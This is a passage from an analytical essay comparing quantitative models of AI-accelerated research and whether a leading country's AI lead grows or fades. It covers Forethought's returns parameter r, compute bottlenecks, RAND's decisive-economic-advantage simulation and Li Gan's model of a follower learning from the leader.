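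Forethought also ran a version of the model in which automation arrives gradually over five years. The chance of making three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of making ten years' progress in one rose to 32 per cent. This is because the version starts earlier, when easier discoveries remain and the ceiling is further away.

### What a six-month head start becomes

Forethought did not apply the model to a race, but a simple illustration is possible. Suppose the leader fully automates its research in month 0 and the follower does so in month 6. The follower has the same amount of compute, copies nothing, and repeats the leader's path exactly. Let n be the number of times software has doubled since automation. If the first doubling takes about a month, as in one of the March paper's examples, and there is no penalty for parallel work (p = 1), then

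dn/dt = 2^(n(1 − 1/r)) per month.

Writing k for 1 − 1/r, the solution for any r other than 1 is

n(t) = −log₂(1 − k·t·ln 2) / k.

The table gives the leader's advantage in doublings, with and without Forethought's median penalty. Software stops improving after 30 doublings, or about a billionfold.

| r | p | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
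| 1 | any | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the follower is six months behind until both sides reach the ceiling, just as the second car in Kokotajlo's example stays three seconds behind the first. The rows differ only in the capability gap. When r is 0.7, the leader's software is eleven times as good as the follower's at month 6 but only about three times as good at month 12, and the advantage keeps shrinking even though nobody copies anything. When r is 1, the leader's software stays 64 times as good. When r is 2 and there is no penalty, the leader reaches any ceiling in under three months, before the follower has started.

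If software progress has a ceiling, even an enormous lead is temporary. In the last row, the leader reaches the best software its chips allow before its rival has automated AI research, but the follower reaches the same ceiling before month 9. If r declines towards the ceiling, as Forethought assumes, the follower catches up slightly more gradually. With r starting at 2 and the ceiling 30 doublings away, the leader is about 26 doublings ahead at month 6 and about one ahead at month 12. The explosive case therefore gives the leader a few months of overwhelming superiority. Whether that becomes a lasting advantage depends on what the leader can do with it outside AI research before the follower catches up.

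Assuming equal compute is generous to China. In Forethought's equations, having fewer chips means fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, and the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.6. A follower with one eleventh of the leader's chips, the ratio in the study that Anthropic cites, would take about 4.2 times as long for each doubling. It would need 25 months to make the progress the leader made in its first six, and the calendar lag would grow whatever the value of r. In this model, a lasting difference in chips lengthens the lag more than an early start does.

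### Why estimates of r straddle 1

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. If efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, r is 1. Forethought found the best data for image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI estimates an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's March paper also lists Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), game-playing systems that learn by trial and error (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5).

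In the August paper, Forethought starts from 1.4 and reaches its median of 1.2 after five adjustments. It first doubles the figure, because more efficient training can also produce more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old ones. It then raises the figure to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Next, it lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because discoveries get harder before full automation arrives. Several of these adjustments rest on judgement, and leaving out either of the upward ones would put r below 1.

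If r falls as software improves, then the sooner full automation arrives, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

Later estimates are also close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and two of the three ranges extend below 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use a value of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

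The reason is that the two growth rates are similar. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for research staff. The ratio of the two rates is therefore close to 1, and a moderate error in either can move it from one side of 1 to the other. Some errors may be larger than that. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they measure different things. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

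According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r come from years in which compute grew very fast, so they probably credit software research with gains that came from having more chips, which makes r look too high. The estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and this makes r look too low. The number of researchers is hard to count because language models have borrowed ideas from image recognition and other fields. Economists tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

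Even an accurate value of r would not be enough to predict how quickly a lead grows. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of the estimates they cite, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, after eight or nine doublings. Their figures imply that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research. Forethought assumes that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r and Forethought's median penalty for this effect, a tenfold increase in pace would take about 40 doublings.

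### Whether researchers can replace chips

The most important objection is that a fixed stock of chips could not test ideas as fast as a million automated researchers might produce them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds back research however many researchers there are.

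They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they used raw computing power, but about zero when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. The price of a single calculation has fallen steeply, but frontier models have grown so much that a frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay.

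An elasticity of 2.58 would leave an explosion possible if the returns to research were high enough. With an elasticity near zero, an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress could take off even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also lacked good data on how companies divided their compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by a constant factor,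 the estimated elasticity would not change. If the true ratio shifted over the years, the estimate would change, and the pessimistic answer is especially sensitive to such shifts.

Forethought had already answered the objection in several ways. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose better experiments, and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Research could also shift to methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. Forethought nevertheless concedes in its March paper that fixed hardware would reduce r, and lowers its estimate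 from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

The argument about cheaper experiments is the weakest of these. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. If a company uses the savings to train a more capable model, a test at that model's scale still takes the same share of the company's chips. Predicting large-scale results from small experiments is more promising, because it would reduce the need for frontier-sized tests. But some discoveries only show their value at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when compute is plentiful but relatively small ones when it is scarce.

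One of Forethought's reasons for its estimate could also count against it. In the August paper, Forethought cuts r only from 4 to 3 to account for compute no longer growing, partly because past growth in compute never increased the number of frontier-sized experiments. But if progress depends on those experiments, the pessimistic half of Whitfill and Wu's results applies, and adding researchers achieves little.

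If raw compute matters instead, the growth equation implies a larger cut to r. Once compute is fixed, an estimate of r made while labour and compute were both growing has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research. With Forethought's weight of a half, the values of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite become 0.6 to 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and using a third as the weight gives 0.4 to 0.6. These values rise back above 1 only if, as Forethought believes, gains in capability are worth much more than the standard efficiency measures record.

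A compute bottleneck would therefore make a software intelligence explosion less likely, and a leader's early start would lose value over time. It would also strengthen Anthropic's case for export controls.

### Retraining time

Long training runs could also slow the feedback loop. If every generation of AI needed a training run lasting months, the loop could repeat only a few times a year.

Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. Suppose training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. The August paper tests this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of research doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software each time. This barely changes the results. The chance of three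 years' progress in one year is 57 per cent with the requirement and 56 per cent without it, partly because the same rule softens the slowdown in simulations where progress fizzles.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines what happens if training time cannot keep shrinking. Forethought's basic equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into research immediately. Ord instead models separate rounds, in which one AI system designs and builds the next. He proves that capability can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the rounds become arbitrarily short quickly enough. If each round takes at least a week, for example, no amount of improvement per round will produce a true singularity, although growth could still be extremely fast.

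Ord thinks each round very likely has a minimum length, and sketches an explosion in three phases. Growth first accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles into a steady exponential at machine speed, and it finally levels off near a ceiling. In the middle phase, a head start behaves as it does when r is 1. If each round lasted a month and doubled software quality, a leader six months ahead would stay six doublings ahead until it approached the ceiling. Ord warns that such a gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

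### Before automation is complete

Forethought's main model begins with full automation, but companies will automate their research piece by piece. Tadepalli models that process and finds that an explosion requires AI to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, so that the same chips supply more labour. Otherwise, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. AI must also learn new tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from becoming the bottleneck.

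Forethought's r covers both kinds of progress in one number, on the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

To estimate how fast AI learns new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. The resulting return is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and the threshold is 1. Both returns exceed the threshold in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could lower that probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in four fifths of the simulations. Faster gains on tests of research skill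 would not ease it unless the models also became cheaper to run for the same work.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research has already passed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and calculate that progress keeps itself accelerating if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent and rising, about three fifths of the threshold. However, this estimate is based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them.

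They also describe how the loop could pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI might speed up only some parts of model development, such as making code run faster on existing chips, where a program can check each result quickly. If that code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, it can become only twice as fast. A company that automated such work first would pull ahead in a "growth spurt". Its rivals could close the gap once they had automated the same work, because by then the leader would have little left to gain from it.

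## RAND's simulation of a lasting economic lead

Forethought's equations describe one AI developer with a fixed stock of chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, models the economies of two rival countries or blocs, a leader and a follower, at a time when AI can do any job a person can do. The leader can pull ahead by having better AI, by using it more widely, or by spending its extra income on chips.

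Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. It is a weaker, economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a country that has it may be unable to coerce anyone and could still lose it if conditions change. The definition concerns the direction of the gap, not its size, so a country can have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly ahead.

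### Three gaps

The model tracks only the differences between the two sides, in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times and 4.6 a hundred times. The technology gap, x, compares how productive the two sides' AI is. The deployment gap, z, compares how much of the economy's work AI does. The hardware gap, h, compares chips, data centres and electricity supply. Three equations give the yearly change in each:

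dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λh·h + μ·y

(The Greek letters are Sytsma's, and they mean different things from Forethought's.)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, the gap closes as the follower copies and invests.

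The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. Better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ), and using AI produces data and experience that improve the technology (β). If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, the shortage slows deployment (τ). Only the AI that runs produces learning. The income gap, y, lets the leader buy more hardware (μ). When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y equals x + z. In a slower version of the model, factories and equipment take years to build up, so income lags behind technology.

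### When a lead feeds itself

The most important number is λx, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's, so a leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good has a gap of 0.4. If nothing else affects the gap and λx is −0.14, the gap halves every five years, and after 20 years the leader is less than 3 per cent ahead. If λx is +0.14, the gap doubles every five years. Each doubling squares the ratio, which rises from 1.5 to 2.2, then to 5, 25 and, after 20 years, about 600.

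λx is positive when the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can copy the improvements, and negative when copying outweighs any research advantage the lead brings.

The other links can still make a lead grow when λx is negative. With plentiful hardware, and once the head start is over, a lead disappears only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition requires that the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to shrink on their own. The second requires that this tendency outweigh how much each gap widens the other. If λx and λz are both −0.2, each gap alone would halve in three and a half years. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the lead fades. With both at 0.3, it eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year.

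Sytsma assumes that λz is always negative, because other countries eventually adopt AI too. Any positive λx therefore makes the lead grow, because λx·λz is then negative and so less than β·ρ, which is never negative. Even a λx of 0.01 is enough, although by itself it would take about 70 years to double the gap.

### How much of the speed-up survives copying

Sytsma had no historical example of a positive λx to measure, so used a short calculation to set the top of λx's range. The calculation starts from Forethought's March 2025 estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and that automated research would make this three to six times as fast.

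1. A doubling every six months is 1.4 log units of progress a year.
2. If automation makes progress four times as fast, the leader gains an extra three times 1.4, or 4.2 units a year.
3. Half of that matters for technology in the wider economy, which leaves 2.1.
4. A quarter of the remainder survives as a lead after the follower has copied what it can, which leaves about 0.53.

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The assumption that a quarter survives reduces the whole fast-follower dispute to one number, which Sytsma chose "for simplicity" without citing any evidence. The result is proportional to that number.

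| Share of the speed-up that survives copying | λx | Time for the technology gap to double by itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 5% | 0.11 | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 25% (Sytsma's choice) | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.05 | 8 months |
| All | 2.1 | 4 months |

The other inputs matter less. λx is 0.41 if software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and 0.86 if it rises tenfold, the highest estimate they cite. Forethought's later median estimate of the speed-up is eightfold, and with that figure λx would still be 0.53 if only about a ninth of the gain remained after copying.

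The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automates its own six months later, the leader's extra speed lasts six months, but Sytsma's simulation keeps λx constant for 20 years.

The calculation's units also don't match the model's. The calculation gives the amount the leader gains each year, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. A leader that gained a steady 0.53 a year would be 5.3 log units ahead after ten years. With a λx of 0.53, a gap of 0.1 grows by only about 0.05 a year, and a gap of 4 by more than 2. The yearly gains are equal only when the gap is exactly 1 log unit, a ratio of about 2.7. A steady speed-up belongs in φ, the head start. A positive λx is a stronger assumption, that the leader's research advantage grows with its lead. In Forethought's model, this happens between equally equipped rivals only when r is above 1.

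### Results of 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, split evenly among eight combinations of head start and speed of investment, and drew most of the rates at random from wide ranges. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. A leader starting from parity would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year to reach that ratio. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

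| Head start | Investment | Lead disappears | Lead grows but stays below a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
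| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead disappears, because the head start does not appear in the model's conditions for a stable rivalry. It only determines how far apart the two sides are when the other forces take over, and therefore how soon a growing lead becomes extreme. In this model, a lead can last after a head start of only three months or disappear after one of two years.

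Slow investment delays a growing lead but doesn't reverse it. Many of the growing leads are small. In simulation runs where the lead grows without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30 per cent above the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) have a positive λx. Sytsma labels these runs as containing an intelligence explosion. They take about ten years on average to reach the threshold. The label depends only on the sign of λx, so wider deployment and extra hardware may also have contributed to the gap in many of them.

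### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma treats every value of λx between −0.30 and 0.50 as equally likely. Five eighths of that range lies above zero, so the lead is self-reinforcing by assumption in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. These results therefore don't establish that a lasting economic lead is about as likely as not.

About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. If λx had been positive in only a quarter of the runs and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 24 per cent instead of 51. The simulation shows what happens for each sign of λx but provides no evidence about which sign is more likely.

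Sytsma bases the negative half of the range on studies of how quickly the results of research and development lose their value. Economists usually assume they lose 15 per cent a year. These studies describe ordinary technologies, and the positive half of the range has no precedent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback loop is still below its threshold, which is a reason to put less weight on positive values today, though they expect the loop to strengthen. However, if half of a fourfold speed-up remained after copying, λx would be about twice the highest value that Sytsma tried.

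The ranges for learning and deployment also favour divergence. Sytsma draws β and ρ uniformly from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that neither has any empirical precedent. Their product averages 0.25. With unlimited hardware, a lead shrinks only if λx·λz exceeds βρ, and when λx is negative, λx·λz is never more than about 0.11. Most leads would therefore grow even without self-improvement. Many of them disappear in the simulation only because the leader runs short of hardware.

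Sytsma describes the results as conditional, not as forecasts. Sytsma is less careful in a shorter post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, inferring from the share of extreme runs that decisive outcomes do not require exceptional assumptions. That inference depends on whether it is exceptional for a lead to grow faster than copying can erode it for 20 years, which is the point in dispute.

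### Growth through revenue and hardware

Sytsma also describes two ways a country might build a lasting lead without self-improving AI. One is a "development flywheel", in which wider use of AI produces data that improve it, which leads to still wider use. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap this way, because a leader that deploys AI so quickly soon runs out of hardware.

The other 80 runs without self-improvement depend on reinvestment. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and so earns more again. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the lead can grow if

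β·μ > λx·(λh + μ).

Suppose that λx and λh are both −0.15 and μ is 0.05, so the right-hand side is 0.015. If β is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If β is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.025 and the lead grows. A chip shortage slows both the leader and the follower, but it can protect the lead if the leader's income lets it overcome the shortage sooner. Runs of this kind reach the hundredfold mark late, after a median of about 14.5 years.

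Part of this loop already exists. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company with better models earns more and can buy more chips and data, whether or not AI changes the whole economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The research firm Rhodium Group puts the total for seven leading Chinese developers at $10.7 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports about $4 billion for ByteDance, the largest of them, and about $500 million for DeepSeek.

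Much of the American revenue goes into computing. Huxiu's *Anthropic公开招股书* (2026), an account of Anthropic's stock market prospectus, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 54.9 per cent of it on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic has also signed non-cancellable contracts for about $269 billion of computing.

But revenue does not pay for most of this expansion. In the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, while investors and lenders supplied $110.8 billion. A company with little revenue can still raise money if investors expect it to grow or a government wants it to succeed. By Rhodium's estimates, investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct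 investment in Chinese AI. Partly for these reasons, America's lead in infrastructure spending is smaller than its lead in revenue. Rhodium expects about $800 billion of data centre investment in the United States in 2026 and $139 billion of AI infrastructure investment by Chinese companies. That is a ratio of nearly six to one, compared with about ten to one for revenue.

The hardware gap may not even be growing in the sense Sytsma's model uses. Caixin Global (2026) cites International Energy Agency forecasts that American data centre capacity will rise from 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 100 in 2030, and Chinese capacity from 28 to 67. The difference would grow from 24 to 33 gigawatts, but the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. Sytsma measures gaps as logarithms of ratios, so the hardware gap would shrink by about 8 per cent a year.

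Gigawatts are a crude measure, however, because they leave out how much computing each chip does with its electricity and include data centres that do little AI work. The credit rating agency Moody's, also cited by Caixin Global, expects the spending gap to widen the difference in computing infrastructure. It notes that Chinese companies have smaller revenues and pay more for capital, although they build more cheaply.

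In the shorter post, Sytsma suggests that reinvestment could favour China, which has shown it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. Export controls that keep China from the frontier might then not be enough. The revenue figures do not yet support this, though some Chinese companies are growing very quickly from a small base. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August.

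Reinvestment also conflicts with secrecy. A leader has to sell its AI widely to pay for chips, and every sale gives followers something to study. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, raises the same problem. Davidson argues that a bloc with more than half of the world's output could outgrow everyone else if AI made larger economies grow faster. The objection he finds most convincing is that the rest of the world would copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, and the government would have to give up a great deal of income to stop them.

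Sytsma draws every rate independently, so the simulation includes leaders that profit from selling AI everywhere but lose almost nothing to imitation. If wide sales speed up copying, such leaders are less likely in reality than in the simulation.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a growing lead. For each run that ended in a hundredfold gap, Sytsma went back to the point where the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, changed some of the rates, and reran the simulation from there.

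One response, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. Its strong form cuts reinvestment in hardware and learning from deployment by 30 per cent each, worsens hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.06. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the spread of the leader's AI to other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers.

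| Response | Strength | Hundredfold gap averted, runs with self-improvement | Hundredfold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

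When strong denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with self-improvement and 6.9 years in runs without it. The 6.9-year average comes from only about 80 cases.

Another reason the response does poorly against self-improvement is that it is small. Reducing λx by 0.06 can make it negative only if it started below 0.06, as about one in eight of the positive values in Sytsma's range do. A follower that could cut λx by 0.3 would do much better. Since the model contains only gaps, faster copying by the follower would lower λx just as slower research by the leader would. Sytsma did not test a large improvement in copying, the response the fast-follower argument recommends.

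In the simulation, the follower imposes denial measures on the leader. If the United States leads, the results therefore apply to Chinese measures against America. They do not show whether American export controls would preserve an American lead, even though Sytsma's examples of denial, such as controls on advanced chips, resemble American policy towards China.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial averts about a quarter of extreme outcomes if the follower acts early and far fewer if it waits. It fits the other runs less well, because timing in the early stages hardly affects how often strong denial succeeds, and at a fivefold gap strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

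### Constant rates and endless growth

Several of the model's simplifications affect how far its results apply to the American lead over China. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which is far from true today. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. But while people still do much of the work, wider deployment adds less to income, which weakens the deployment and reinvestment loops. The model also leaves out alliances, most trade, and the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

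The assumption of constant rates matters more. If λx is 0.5 and the leader starts with technology only 1 per cent better, the technology gap after 20 years is about 220 log units, or 95 orders of magnitude. By comparison, Forethought guesses that AI training efficiency can improve by another 8 to 14 orders of magnitude. Runs reach the hundredfold mark long before the gap becomes this implausible, so the error does not necessarily invalidate the count of extreme runs. But λx would have to fall at some point, and the follower would have a chance to catch up once the lead stopped compounding.

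Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that the pressure to catch up might increase with the gap, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. If so, fewer leads would grow, and a lead that would otherwise grow forever would level off at a very large size. For example, suppose λx starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.1 for every log unit of the technology gap. With no other forces at work, the gap settles at 3 log units, a ratio of about 20. If λx falls by only 0.05 per unit, the gap settles at 6 log units, a ratio of about 400. Sytsma does not estimate how strongly catch-up responds to the gap, so we can't tell from the model which of these outcomes to expect.

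It also cannot give the lead in months. A hundredfold gap puts the follower 20 years behind if the leader's income has grown by 26 per cent a year, but only two years behind if it has grown tenfold a year. To distinguish these cases, a model has to track each side's progress separately. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does this, and uses diffusion from the leader to set the follower's catch-up time.

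## Li Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote *Agreements Have a Clock* mainly to ask how two countries could verify a pause in AI development, but the paper's equation for the follower applies equally to a race. The equation treats copying as a separate source of progress, whereas Forethought left copying out and Sytsma included it only as part of a single net rate.

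### The leader's path

The model covers a takeoff period. It begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, is measured on a scale that puts the first of these milestones at 0 and the other at 1. The leader's progress per month is

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(x·K)

K is the leader's stock of compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes into capability research, which is one half at full speed. The factor 10^F represents how much AI helps research, so the same chips produce ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the start. Because of the square root, a company must quadruple its research compute to double its pace.

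Gan assumes that the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and chooses the constant θ to match. The leader then needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three more to finish. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates from the same equations that a developer using half as much of its compute for research would take only 22.1 months instead of 18.

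### The follower's two sources of progress

The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through learning from the leader:

dF_B/dt = a · 2^(t/12) · 10^(F_B) + δ · (F − F_B)

In the first term, a is the monthly pace of the follower's own research at the start of the takeoff, measured at capability 0, which Gan sets at 0.0016. The factor 2^(t/12), with t in months, reflects growing compute, and 10^(F_B) again represents the help from AI. At the same date and the same capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

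Gan calls the second term algorithmic diffusion. Each month the follower absorbs a fixed share, δ = 0.106, of the gap between the leader's capability and its own. If the follower moves ahead, it has nothing left to copy, so the term becomes zero.

The follower starts six months behind, at a capability of −0.058, slightly short of the first milestone. In the first month, its own research adds about 0.0014 and learning from the leader adds about 0.0062, so learning accounts for 81 per cent of its initial progress.

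### Why a six-month lag takes a year to close

If the leader stops at the start of the takeoff, the follower closes about three fifths of the gap in the first six months. Learning from the leader shrinks in proportion to the gap, so by then it supplies only about half of the follower's progress. The remaining two fifths take another six months, and the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own slow research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice the calendar lag of six months.

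Gan derives a formula for a simpler case, in which the follower's own research adds a constant amount, a, each month and the gap is G when the leader stops:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader would lag by G/(a + δG) months. If it learned nothing from the leader, its lag and catch-up time would both equal G/a. The more it depends on learning from the leader, the more its catch-up time exceeds its lag.

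In the full model, Gan varies this dependence while keeping the follower six months behind:

| Share of initial progress from learning | Own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

In Li Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than its lag, because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time.

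If Chinese companies get most of their progress from American models and methods, as supporters of export controls often argue, a pause threatens a six-month American lead less than it seems to. Gan calculates that such a follower would not overtake the leader even if the leader cut capability research from 50 per cent of its compute to just under 1 per cent. But the takeoff would then last almost four years, and the follower would be practically level by the end.

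The follower in the first row may be too weak to represent China, because its own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. A follower with one eleventh of the leader's compute, which is the ratio in the study that Anthropic cites, would therefore do research at 0.30 of the leader's pace and need about nine months to catch up.

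### Where the 81 per cent comes from

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from American research. Gan's figure follows from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, which in *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 18-month takeoff comes from the same post, which offers it "for the sake of example". Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates of what either country can do.

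The result is sensitive to these inputs. In the simpler formula, with a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of four months implies that learning supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58 per cent. Over this range of lags, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible, the implied learning rate falls from about 24 per cent of the gap each month to 7 per cent.

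### When both sides run at full speed

A solution of Gan's two equations with these values gives the following path when neither side holds back.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.042 | −0.033 | 0.075 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.132 | 5.8 |
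| 12 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.196 | 0.297 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 0.599 | 0.238 | 0.361 | 5.3 |
| 17 | 0.749 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 5.1 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 0.645 | 4.9 |

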